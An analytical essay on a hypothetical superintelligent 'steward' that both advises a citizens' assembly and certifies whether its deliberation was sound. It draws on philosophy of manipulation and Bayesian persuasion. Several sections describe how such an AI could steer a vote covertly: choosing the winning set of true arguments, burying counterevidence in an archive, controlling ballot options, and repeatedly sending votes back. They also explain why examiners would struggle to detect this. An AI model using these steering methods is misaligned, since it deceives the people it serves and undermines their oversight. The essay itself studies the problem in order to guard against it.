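# An AI steward certifying human deliberation that it has itself shaped

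## How a steward comes to certify decisions it has advised on

An AI steward is a superintelligent AI that looks after a civilization's affairs and has the job of respecting what its people decide, though not necessarily every decision. People can vote in a panic or because of a false report, and few would want a powerful system to carry out the result regardless. Under one natural rule, *process-based deference*, the steward follows a human decision if people reached it through sound deliberation, whether or not the steward agrees with it. *Deliberation* is the process by which people gather information, weigh reasons and reach a decision, alone or together. *Certification* is the finding that a deliberation was sound, and under the simplest version of the rule the steward makes that finding.

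The steward also advises people, because it knows far more than anyone else about nearly every question they will vote on. They ask it for facts, forecasts and arguments, and it then rules on a deliberation based largely on what it told them. A dishonest steward could abuse this arrangement, but even one that sincerely wants people to decide for themselves can't inform them without affecting what they decide.

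*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on the risk of human extinction from AI, includes *AI-assisted deliberation* among its twenty-nine directions for technical work. This is the capability of a computer system to help people reflect on information and reach decisions that they "reflectively endorse". The help may include arguments too complex for a person to discover alone, or even to reason through fully afterwards. Critch and Krueger compare the person to a busy executive, who chooses better with good advisers but, by depending on them, becomes vulnerable to accidental or intentional manipulation. They wanted such help mainly for the people who oversee powerful AI systems, so that these overseers would be less likely to miss a system with the wrong aims. But they warned that the tools could also distract overseers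 from key safety considerations. They thought that helping people deliberate without accidentally misleading them might require an operational definition of "misleading", which they left for later work.

Critch and Krueger treat deference as a separate research problem from assistance. In their example, a doctor feels sure that a bed-ridden but alert patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires her to ask him first, and she expects him to say no. If he does, she may not slip the drug in with his other medicines. A steward has to both assist and defer to the same people on the same decision, and if it helped to shape their reflection, it also helped to shape whatever they endorse on reflection.

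### Why defer to a process

Deference makes a difference only when the steward disagrees with the human decision. If it deferred only when it agreed, human decisions would change nothing, since it would have done the same thing anyway. If it deferred on small matters and decided the large ones itself, people would control things like the bus timetable but not the questions they care about most. A milder rule would require better deliberation for graver decisions. Some medical ethicists defend a similar sliding scale for patients' competence. This rule is compatible with process-based deference, though it gives the certifier more room for judgment in exactly the cases where a misjudgment would do the most harm.

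Unconditional deference also seems bad. Critch and Krueger imagine an AI that manages a city's electrical grid and defers to a single person's decision to shut it down, and many people suffer or die as a result. A condition on how people reach a decision could prevent this without giving the steward a veto over what they conclude.

Law and medicine already have similar rules. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help the person decide have failed. A professional who both gives this help and judges whether the person can decide has the steward's double role on a smaller scale. In medicine, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one patient with no expertise can veto a treatment that many expert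 physicians recommend. For example, a Jehovah's Witness who understands the risks may refuse a blood transfusion even when the refusal will probably kill her.

The encyclopedia entry reviews several reasons for giving a non-expert a veto, and some are weaker for a steward than for a doctor. One is protection, since patients usually know their own good better than an overconfident doctor does. This argument is weak when the adviser is a superintelligence. The entry itself considers patients who refuse treatments that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had. The argument from autonomy, that people should run their lives by their own plans, is stronger because it doesn't require them to choose well. The argument from non-domination, that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control, is also stronger. Domination is already a concern in medicine because doctors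 know more than patients, and the gap in knowledge between a steward and a civilization would be far wider. One objection to the non-domination argument is that close monitoring can keep doctors in check even without a consent rule, but it isn't clear who could monitor a steward that closely.

The medical comparison is limited, though, because a patient's refusal mostly concerns her own body, and the consent requirement applies only when third parties aren't in severe danger. A civilization's decisions bind people who took no part in them, including people not yet born. The authority of a collective decision must therefore come partly from something else, such as fair representation, which sound deliberation doesn't guarantee.

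The preprint *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) applies the medical rule directly to AI. It proposes an AI that acts as a "steward of human choice". The AI may offer help and information, but it does not override a competent person's informed refusal, even of life-saving help. This rule applies only if the person is competent and informed. If the AI supplied the information, then by honouring the refusal it also certifies that it informed the person adequately.

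### What soundness requires

The usual tests of whether a decision is sound have much in common. For individual patients, valid consent is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. For whole communities, the closest working model is free, prior and informed consent, the principle that governments and companies should seek an indigenous people's agreement before starting projects that affect it. The United Nations' *Report of the International Workshop on Methodologies* (2005) records a discussion of that principle by 67 experts and observers. Together, the medical and communal versions require relevant information, enough time, competence, and freedom from pressure and manipulation.

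According to the workshop, a community should learn a project's size, pace, purpose, duration and reversibility, along with its likely economic, social, cultural and environmental effects, in a language and form that its members fully understand. Informed consent does not require disclosing every fact. Courts and ethicists have used three standards for how much a doctor must tell a patient: what professionals customarily disclose, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, and what this particular patient would find relevant given her own values. A consent form that covers every serious risk can become too long for patients to understand.

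Time means that the request comes well before any work begins and respects the community's own way of reaching consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* lists the parts of competence as understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice, and some accounts add a set of values.

The workshop took the word "free" to exclude coercion, intimidation and manipulation. For a certifier, manipulation is quite different from the other two, because people under threat usually know it and can complain, while people being manipulated may feel entirely free. Manipulation is roughly influence that wrongs or misleads a person, though philosophers dispute what makes influence manipulative. Many indigenous representatives held that a consent process may end in a yes or a no, and that nobody should fix the outcome in advance. Participants also raised practical problems, including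 who should supply the information.

### The settlement assembly

A citizens' assembly might have to decide whether to begin settling other star systems now or wait fifty years. Once the ships had left, nobody could call them back, and people on Earth would have little say over the societies the settlers formed. The steward would write the briefings and answer all the members' questions, and it would have its own view of the right decision. After the vote, it would rule on whether the deliberation was sound, and it would carry out the decision only if it was.

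The requirement to inform the members conflicts with the ban on manipulating them. The steward has to tell them about propulsion, the odds that a colony survives, what fifty more years of research would probably achieve and what would be lost by waiting. It knows millions of relevant facts, but the members can absorb perhaps a few hundred pages, so it has to choose which facts to include, what order to put them in and how much space to give each. A human civil servant makes the same choices but mostly can't tell how they will affect the vote, whereas the steward can. If it foresees that one accurate briefing will probably lead the assembly to settle and another will probably lead it to wait, then it chooses a likely outcome by presenting either one.

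A smaller version of this problem arises in medicine, where bioethicists ask whether a doctor undermines a patient's consent by beginning and ending a prognosis with the hopeful news, even if the doctor says nothing false.

The test can't forbid all influence. Patients expect a recommendation from their doctor, and the Encyclopedia.com article *Informed Consent* includes one in its list of seven elements of consent, taken from the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress. By that standard, the steward could tell the assembly what it thinks. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) points out that people accept claims more readily from a speaker who seems to know more. The steward does know more, so its opinion might end the discussion. The paper adds that openness about an AI's aims supports rational persuasion only if it is full and non-selective, since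 a partial account can itself be manipulative. A full account of why a superintelligence favours waiting may be too long for any assembly to read.

The steward can't avoid influencing the vote by saying less, because silence has effects too, and the steward can foresee them about as well as it can foresee the effects of speaking. If it knows that the ships' shielding will probably fail and keeps quiet, the members vote on a false belief that it could have corrected. Similarly, a doctor who conceals a grave prognosis deceives the patient without lying. If the steward gives the facts but withholds its opinion, members who are used to hearing its opinion on everything else will try to guess why. Refusing to rule on whether to certify the vote isn't neutral either, because the ships stay where they are until the steward certifies a vote, and waiting is one of the two options the members are choosing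 between.

### Two ways to get the ruling wrong

The steward can err by certifying a decision that it steered or by rejecting a sound decision that it dislikes. Doctors can make similar errors when they assess a patient's capacity to make decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* calls both moral failures, because doctors leave a patient unprotected if they credit her with a capacity she lacks, and take away her power to direct her own life if they deny one she has.

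Suppose the steward favours waiting. If the assembly votes to wait, the risk is false certification. The briefings may have tipped the vote, but nobody has a reason to complain, because the members feel that they decided freely and the steward got the answer it thinks right. If the assembly votes to settle, the risk is false rejection. The steward sees a vote that looks plainly mistaken, asks how well-informed people could have cast it, and concludes that they can't have been well informed. It may draw that conclusion in good faith, even though it is also judging its own briefings. Process-based deference was supposed to make the steward's agreement with a decision irrelevant, but that agreement can still affect whether the steward certifies it.

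Under a stricter test, the steward certifies fewer steered decisions but also rejects more sound ones. In the settlement case, wrongly certifying is the worse error, because nobody can undo a steered vote to settle once it is certified, whereas the assembly can meet again next year if the steward rejects a sound one. That is a decent argument for being strict the first time. But if the steward sends every vote for settlement back for further study, it will get its fifty years of waiting without openly overruling anyone.

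### How wide the gap might be

How hard this is depends on how much the people can follow. In his 2025 chapter *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer takes an extreme case, writing the memoirs of imagined humans who serve ants as a superintelligence might serve humanity. He assumes this could be achieved and asks what success would look like in terms of the ants' own concepts.

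In one memoir, the humans may inform the ants but never intervene. They learn to convey where food and predators are, although the warnings don't always save the ants. They cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. In another, humans spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, who remain on Earth because the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and will not alter it. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to spread to other planets themselves, even if their ant hills had to be slightly different. This is close to the assembly's own question, but nobody can ask the ants. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences works out by interpretation what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides, amid controversy, that they would like to travel at nearly the speed of light.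 Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is even meaningful, since ants who could understand the options would no longer be like actual ants.

With a gap that wide, decisions fail the soundness test even without manipulation, because no briefing can inform an ant. A steward of ants could either reject every decision and govern by guesswork, or certify decisions that nobody understood.

Conitzer also considers a milder gap, in which a superintelligence might understand every subject only about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully, with a lot of effort and help. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, citing quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century.

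The settlement assembly falls somewhere between the ants and this hopeful case. Its members know what it means to leave and not come back. They can follow an argument the steward presents and sometimes find a flaw in it, but they can't survey the arguments it left out or work out how they would have voted after a different briefing. This is the kind of *capability asymmetry* that matters for certification, a gap in knowledge, prediction and argument so large that the weaker party cannot check what the stronger one does.

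## What counts as manipulation

A steward needs an account of manipulation to certify that a deliberation was free of it. Robert Noggle, who has proposed two accounts himself, surveys the rival ones in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). In his opening example, Irving has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons. He might then charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, but it's hard to say what they have in common.

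A well-meaning steward would do none of these things. Suppose instead that the steward tells the settlement assembly openly that it favours waiting. Everything in its briefing is true and every argument is sound. It answers every question and puts whatever it left out in an open archive, with a note on how it wrote the briefing. But it had thousands of sound arguments available, some for settling and some for waiting, and it chose the set it predicted would get the assembly to vote for waiting. Whether this *winning briefing* is manipulative depends on the account of manipulation.

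### The main accounts and their counterexamples

It is too narrow to define manipulation as influence that *bypasses reason*, meaning that it changes what people do without engaging their ability to think about it. Subliminal advertising would clearly fit this definition if it worked as well as people imagine. The philosopher Eric Cave defends a narrow version, about appeals to motives that the target isn't conscious of, but he doesn't claim that all manipulation is like this. None of Irving's tactics fully bypasses Tonya's reason. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives a good counterexample, in which a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists quotes Scripture at rallies to win over religious voters. The voters reason about what they hear, and his plan works only because they do, but he still seems to manipulate them. Defining manipulation as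 any non-rational influence is too broad, because it would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

Noggle's own proposal from 1996 is a version of the *trickery* account, which says that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if the person dwells on something less relevant to the choice. Iago does all of this to Othello. But the account may not cover nagging, which is one of the tactics that people most readily call manipulative. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may simply tire his parents out, without giving them any false beliefs or unsuitable emotions.

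Nagging is easier to explain if manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than persuasion but weaker than coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King took this view in their 1986 history of informed consent. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with her. Iago is a counterexample to this view, since he can deceive Othello without pressuring him. Most defenders of the pressure account therefore claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating people. In 2025 Noggle argued that pressure and trickery both work by inducing a mistake, either a faulty mental state or a choice against the person's own better judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it remains to be seen whether the claim about pressure will convince people.

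Other philosophers think that manipulation is essentially *hidden influence*. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. It counts an influence as hidden if the target isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become so. One of Gorin's cases fits this view well. A doctor who thinks a treatment would be wasted on a very old patient tells her, truthfully, that ten per cent of patients don't survive it. She refuses it, though she would have insisted on it if he had said that ninety per cent survive. But people usually notice when they are manipulated by nagging, peer pressure or guilt trips, and often know exactly what the manipulator wants.

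Gorin argues that manipulation doesn't have to interfere with reasoning. In one of his cases, Jacques believes that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques reflects on them calmly, accepts them and kills himself. James didn't exploit a bias or hinder Jacques's thinking, so Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons or sound arguments. In 2018 he defined manipulation as a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. It isn't clear which reasons the influence should track, since the reasons people think they have can differ from the ones they actually have. There also seem to be counterexamples, such as a defence lawyer who picks whatever sound arguments will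 move the jury. Most people wouldn't call this manipulation, because the jury knows that it's her job.

Michael Klenk's account in *Interpersonal Manipulation* is similar but concerns the manipulator's care rather than their aims. He thinks manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. This account is easier to apply to an AI, because a system could be negligent in this way without planning to mislead anyone.

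Manipulation may have no workable definition. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen raises that suspicion in *An Elusive Concept* (2025), after reviewing attempts to define it in terms of persuasion, deception and coercion. He treats manipulation as a matter of degree, depending on features such as how far someone exploits another's weaknesses and how open they are about it. This makes certification difficult, because the steward must either carry out the vote or not, and someone would have to decide how much manipulation is too much. Anne Barnhill's more practical advice is to identify the feature that makes an influence look manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem. A certifier could follow this advice by reporting that the steward chose its arguments for their effect on the vote, and letting others decide whether that was acceptable.

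### Judging the winning briefing

The winning briefing doesn't bypass anyone's reason, because it works only if the members follow its arguments. It probably doesn't trick them either, since it leaves them with true beliefs, unless it distorts their attention. If the steward opens with a vivid description of how a colony might fail, because vivid descriptions win votes, the members may think about that danger more than it deserves. Defenders of the trickery account disagree about whose standard decides whether this is manipulation. Some, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the members' state of mind really is faulty, and by that standard the steward would be manipulating them even if the description is accurate. Noggle's 1996 account asks whether the influencer regards it as faulty, so a steward that sincerely believed the members were attending to the right things would not be manipulating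 them.

On its own, the briefing threatens nobody, so it isn't manipulative on the pressure account either. But the members know that the steward favours waiting and will rule on their vote. Some may expect it to respond to a vote to settle by sending the matter back for another year of study, and may vote to wait for that reason, much as the patient took the drug to avoid upsetting the doctor. That would be pressure even if the steward never said it might send the matter back.

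Whether the influence is hidden depends on how much the members have to be aware of. They know that the steward is trying to persuade them to wait, but not which features of the briefing will move them, and they couldn't easily find out because they can't reproduce the steward's predictions. Susser and colleagues also require that the influence exploit a weakness, and responding to a good argument isn't normally a weakness. But the members can read only a few hundred pages, and the steward's choice of winning arguments works partly because of this limit. If that limit counts as a weakness, the briefing is manipulative on Susser and colleagues' account.

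The case against the steward is strongest on Gorin's account. The steward chose among sound arguments only by their effect on the vote. It would have chosen different arguments for a different assembly, even though the reasons for waiting would have been the same. The steward might reply that it does track reasons, since it favours waiting only because of the reasons for waiting, whereas James just wanted the money. This reply has some force, but it would equally excuse a steward that used bad arguments for conclusions it had good reason to believe. The steward could meet Klenk's standard more easily, by choosing the arguments that best show the members what is at stake and accepting whatever vote follows.

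The closest match in the literature is probably rational manipulation, as Breakey (2023) calls it in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*. A persuader argues for a thesis she sincerely believes, but deliberately leaves out true information that her listener might take as important evidence against it, because she fears the information would mislead him. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey argues that she usually wrongs him, even if her thesis is true, because he wanted to decide on all the evidence he would have found relevant.

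This differs from putting the best arguments first, which Breakey allows because time and space are always short. That excuse is weaker in long or repeated discussions, and it fails if the persuader mentions evidence only in the fine print to suppress it. The steward's archive could be such fine print, since no member will read more than a small part of it. The steward suppressed the strongest case for settling if it put that case in the archive because few people would find it there, but not if it ran out of room in the briefing. An examiner who read all of the briefing and the archive might still be unable to tell which had happened.

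Any briefing will influence the vote, but this doesn't show that the steward may choose one for its influence. A defender of the steward could argue that it had to choose some arguments and put them in some order, so choosing deliberately can't be manipulative. People make a similar argument for nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is set up that lead people towards better decisions. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so it might as well be the fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the case of a man on his way to a job interview in a packed subway car. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

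The steward might also control the vote without affecting how anyone thinks about it. The political scientist William Riker studied tactics such as gerrymandering and poison-pill amendments, which he described as "structuring the world so you can win". Somebody chose the two options that the assembly votes on. If most members would have preferred to wait ten years, a steward that left that option off the ballot may have decided the outcome before it wrote the briefing. An examiner who looked only at the arguments would miss this.

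### Arguing without pause

Sound arguments can also be disrespectful. Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic if the speaker does it out of distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is theirs to make. For example, a mother might send her adult son a long list of reasons to break off his engagement before he has had time to think about it. He could resent this even if all the reasons are good.

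Suppose that whenever a member leans towards settling, the steward offers a new argument for waiting, and that its arguments are always true, relevant and polite. It does this because it doesn't trust the members to think of these points themselves, and they will almost certainly notice that distrust. Since the decision belongs to them, the steward meets all of Tsai's conditions. But its behaviour might not count as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that continuing to offer someone rational arguments after being told that the arguments are unwelcome is excessive but not manipulative.

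However, persistent argument may become manipulation. Michael Cholbi suggests that people whose resistance has worn down can form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. If a member finally votes to wait because she can't face another argument, her vote is like the parents' decision to buy the phone. No single message would be manipulative, so the examiner would have to look at how many messages the steward sent and how the members felt by the end.

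The steward could say less instead, but silence can be disrespectful as well. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, holds that trying to change people's minds with reasons is an essential way of recognizing their rational agency. A steward that kept its arguments to itself would be treating the members as not worth arguing with. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, suggests a possible compromise. It accepts that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but holds that the wrong is in acting against the person's will. On that view, the steward could argue until the members told it to stop. The members would need a real power to end the discussion, and preferably time afterwards to think without new messages. But the steward could probably predict when they would stop it and put its most effective arguments before that point.

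### What an examiner would have to know

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how anyone could detect manipulation by an AI system whose designers never intended it. They describe manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and review ways of measuring each.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of how the system's actions affect the world and its reward, then checking for a path from its actions to its reward that runs through people's beliefs or choices. An examiner would need to know the whole training set-up to do this, not only the objective, because a system can also learn manipulation by imitating manipulative text. If a steward cares how the civilization fares, such a path will always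 exist, because the assembly's vote affects the civilization. A good steward has this incentive as much as a bad one does, so the examiner learns little from finding it.

*Intent* is more informative but harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an action if it can be understood as reasoning or planning, when it acts, about how its behaviour affects some objective. Under one proposal, an action is intentional if the system had alternatives and expected none of them to serve its goals better. Checking this requires access to the system's goals and its model of the world, which are implicit in many AI systems. Another approach is to change what the system's actions lead to and see whether it acts differently. The examiner could ask whether the steward would have written the same briefing if it had predicted that this briefing would produce a vote to settle. A steward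 that chose arguments for their relevance would have written the same briefing, but the one that wrote the winning briefing would not. To find out, the examiner would have to either rerun the steward under altered conditions or take its word.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them about this is unreliable because they may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say that the system influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system instead. By that measure, almost anything a superintelligence does would be fairly covert, including what it does with good intentions.

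*Harm* depends on comparing how people fared with how they would have fared otherwise, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney builds a comparison of this general kind into his definition of manipulation. The examiner would need to know how the members would have voted without the steward's influence. She can't just compare their views before and after the briefing, because people are supposed to learn from a briefing. She would also have to judge which changes in their views were bad, and on a contested question like space settlement, her answer may depend on which side she is on.

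Much of this information is hard to get from anyone but the steward. The members can describe what they noticed, and engineers may have records of the steward's training, but nobody else can say much about how it chose the briefing or how the assembly would have voted after a different one.

### Two standards in force

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques whose aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

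The winning briefing would probably be legal. It is neither subliminal nor deceptive, and because the Act doesn't define manipulative techniques, a court would face much the same disagreement as the philosophers. Even clear manipulation is outside the ban unless it is at least likely to cause significant harm. A steward could trick the assembly into waiting without harming anyone or breaking the law. This may be a sensible limit for a law that covers every chatbot and shopping site in Europe. But a certifier needs to know whether the members decided for themselves, and they may not have done so even if the result was good for them.

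The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its AI model, Claude, has no such harm requirement. Claude may not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when this is accurate and relevant. The honesty section also forbids deliberately creating a false impression through true statements or selective framing. A steward under these rules could still write the winning briefing if the overall impression it gave was accurate.

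The constitution also includes a disclosure test. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Breakey proposes a similar "sunlight test", which rational manipulation fails because it stops working if the listener understands what the persuader is doing. The two tests can give different results, because a steward convinced it acts for the best might be comfortable disclosing nearly anything, including methods that would stop working once people knew of them. Breakey's test is better for a certifier, since it depends on how the members would react and not on the steward's confidence in itself.

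Disclosure is useful only if people can understand it. Suppose the steward announces that it drafted a million accurate briefings and used the one most likely to produce a vote to wait. Any member could understand this, and many would object. They could ask for the briefing most likely to produce a vote to settle and compare the two. So it is useful for the steward to disclose that it selected arguments for their effect, even to people who couldn't follow how it selected them.

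Manipulation is harder to judge when members would have to understand the steward's method to assess it. The steward might disclose a long technical account of how each paragraph interacts with the members' existing beliefs. Reading it wouldn't help them correct for the influence, and they might trust the steward more for its openness. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. But it's doubtful that people can meaningfully assent to something they can't follow. In Breakey's account, a warning matters partly because it lets the listener look for other sources of information. The assembly has no other source as capable as the steward, and if members ask for a simpler explanation, the steward also decides what to leave out of it.

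### Defining explanation instead

Saying what the steward is allowed to do may be no easier than defining manipulation, because explanation and manipulation can use the same methods. In the LessWrong post *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that shares our values and has something important to tell us. It would simplify, leave out details, emphasize whatever helps us understand and play down whatever would confuse us. A smart manipulator would do the same. Armstrong adds that an AI could manipulate people while telling them the whole truth, just by choosing the order in which it presents the facts. The only difference he finds is whether people understand better afterward. But that is subtle to measure, and rewarding an AI for improving our understanding means rewarding it for aiming at particular states of our minds. He concludes that no boundary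 separates explanation from manipulation, but that explanation still differs from extreme manipulation, and that banning the worst practices might help.

One commenter replied that by this standard a teacher manipulates her students, and that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. The commenter also drew on computer security, where allowing only what is on an approved list is usually safer than blocking only what is on a banned list. Any list of manipulative tactics will miss the ones nobody has thought of, which is a serious problem with a superintelligence. If we could define explanation, we could permit that and nothing else. Armstrong answered that explanation can probably be defined, but he wasn't confident that "explanation with no manipulation" can be.

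Another commenter gave an example that supports his doubt. Put in terms of slot machines, a gambler thinks machine A pays 1 on average and machine B pays 2, when in fact A pays 1/2 and B pays 2/3. She is too optimistic about both, but she plays B, the better machine. An adviser then shows her many genuine results from B. Her estimate for B falls to about 2/3, which is accurate, but her estimate for A is still 1, so she switches to A and earns an average of 1/6 less per play. If the adviser did this on purpose, the commenter would call it manipulation, even though everything she learned was true.

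A steward could do the same to the assembly. If the members are too optimistic about both settling and waiting, an excellent explanation of the dangers of settling may turn them against it, even if waiting is worse. To prevent this, a rule that permits only explanation would have to cover the whole set of explanations as well as each one. For instance, it could require the members to understand both options about equally well before they vote, which someone could check with the kind of questions a teacher sets. A test on both machines would have shown that the gambler was wrong about A.

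Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He considers an AI that gives people relevant information without caring what they end up wanting, which sounds like what process-based deference requires. He rejects the idea because he thinks nobody can explain something new and counterintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A good explainer notices where people are confused and works out how to correct them, and since beliefs and desires are entangled, this also affects what they want. But Byrnes admits that the explainer is nominally trying to change what people believe, which leaves some room to distinguish this from trying to change what they want. A steward could work hard to make sure the members understood the risks of radiation without choosing its explanations by how they would vote. It would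 know that better understanding was likely to change some votes, but it wouldn't switch to a worse explanation to change more of them.

Byrnes also suspects that whether people call an influence counsel or manipulation depends partly on whether they like the result. If a steward learned the word "manipulation" from the way people use it, its own view of a vote would have one more way to affect its ruling. An approved list of explanations would be safer in this respect, because someone could check whether the members understood both options before anyone knew how they would vote.

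## How true information can steer a decision

The winning briefing depends on the steward being able to find true arguments that would win the vote. The steward could try to sway the members by choosing which facts they hear, ordering and wording those facts to suit its purpose, choosing when to present them, or relying on the trust it has earned over years of being right. None of these methods requires a false statement, and selecting facts can work even on people who reason perfectly.

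### Picking the best of many true messages

Some invented numbers can illustrate how much selection could do. Suppose that each true message the steward could send shifts the assembly's support for waiting by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. About two thirds of the messages then move support by less than a point either way. If the steward picks twenty messages at random, their effects mostly cancel out, and the total has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of about 4.5 points (the square root of twenty).

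Now suppose the steward drafts ten messages for each of the twenty places in its briefing, predicts the effect of each, and uses the one most favourable to waiting. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so twenty of them add up to about 31 points. With a hundred drafts for each place, the average winner is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the total is about 50 points. An assembly that began with 40 per cent support for waiting would end up at 71 per cent with ten drafts per place and 90 per cent with a hundred, even though a check of all twenty messages for accuracy would find nothing wrong.

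These totals rest on generous assumptions, including that the steward predicts each effect exactly and that the drafts are independent. If its predictions had only a 0.3 correlation with the real effects, ten drafts would gain it about 9 points. Ten drafts on the same subject will probably have similar effects, and if they shared three quarters of their variation, the gain would fall by half, to about 15 points. The example also adds the effects together, although later arguments often partly repeat earlier ones. If each message had 10 per cent less effect than the one before, the total would be about 14 points. With all three problems at once, the total would be about 2 points. Support also can't rise above 100 per cent, so there is less to gain in an assembly that already leans towards waiting.

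A superintelligence would probably handle the first two problems better than the third. It could predict people more accurately and write more varied drafts, but a tenth argument for the same conclusion couldn't be as striking as the first.

The example also assumes that the members take each message at face value. If they knew they were seeing the best of ten, they could allow for this, as people do when they read a job reference. Perfectly rational members would allow for it completely, so the steward couldn't shift their beliefs in its favour on average. But a well-known result in economics shows that even openness and good reasoning aren't enough to protect a vote.

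### The prosecutor and the rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and she convicts if the evidence raises that probability to at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows what he chose and why, and she updates her beliefs correctly, using Bayes' rule.

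Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the prosecutor chooses an investigation that reveals the truth in every case, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of a hundred defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the result points to guilt, the judge correctly concludes that the probability of guilt is 0.5, and she convicts. (In the model, she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, but a very slightly more accurate investigation would remove the tie.) She knows that the other 40 are innocent and acquits them. So she convicts 60 per cent of defendants while knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty.

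This is possible because probability theory requires only that the judge's possible final beliefs average out to her starting belief. She has a 60 per cent chance of ending up at 0.5 and a 40 per cent chance of ending up at 0, which averages out to the 0.3 she started with. Her verdict flips to guilty at 0.5, so raising her belief further gains the prosecutor nothing. He therefore gives her just enough evidence to convict, which lets him get convictions more often. In this example, his highest possible conviction rate is the starting probability divided by the threshold. If the judge required a probability of 0.75, he could get convictions in only 40 per cent of cases.

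The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With it, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, which is also 70. Although she receives only true information and draws the correct conclusions from it, her verdicts become more favorable to the prosecutor without becoming more accurate.

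The assembly could be in the same position. Suppose the members think there is a 0.3 probability that waiting is the better choice, and will vote to wait if the evidence raises it to 0.5. The steward agrees about the probability but prefers to wait, because it gives more weight than they do to avoiding an irreversible mistake. It commissions the studies, publishes their designs in advance and reports every result. It could still choose designs that make a vote to wait twice as likely as it would be if the studies settled the question.

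Votes are especially open to this kind of steering because they have only a few possible outcomes. If the members instead chose how many ships to send, in direct proportion to their confidence in settling, a steward that wanted as few ships as possible could not lower the average number by designing the studies cleverly.

The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's threshold. If it were really 0.55, his investigation would never persuade her and she would acquit everyone. A cautious prosecutor would leave some margin for error and so win fewer convictions. A steward that could predict the members well would need very little margin.

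Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome would be the same even if the prosecutor could withhold unwelcome results, as long as he couldn't falsify them and the judge knew which investigation he chose. They also show that he couldn't do better with any other way of communicating with her. This puts an upper limit on how far anyone could steer a perfectly rational judge, but the steward could steer people further if they forget to allow for how it chose its evidence.

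In the model, less information can pass between the two sides when their preferences are closer, so a steward whose aims are close to the members' own will not necessarily tell them more.

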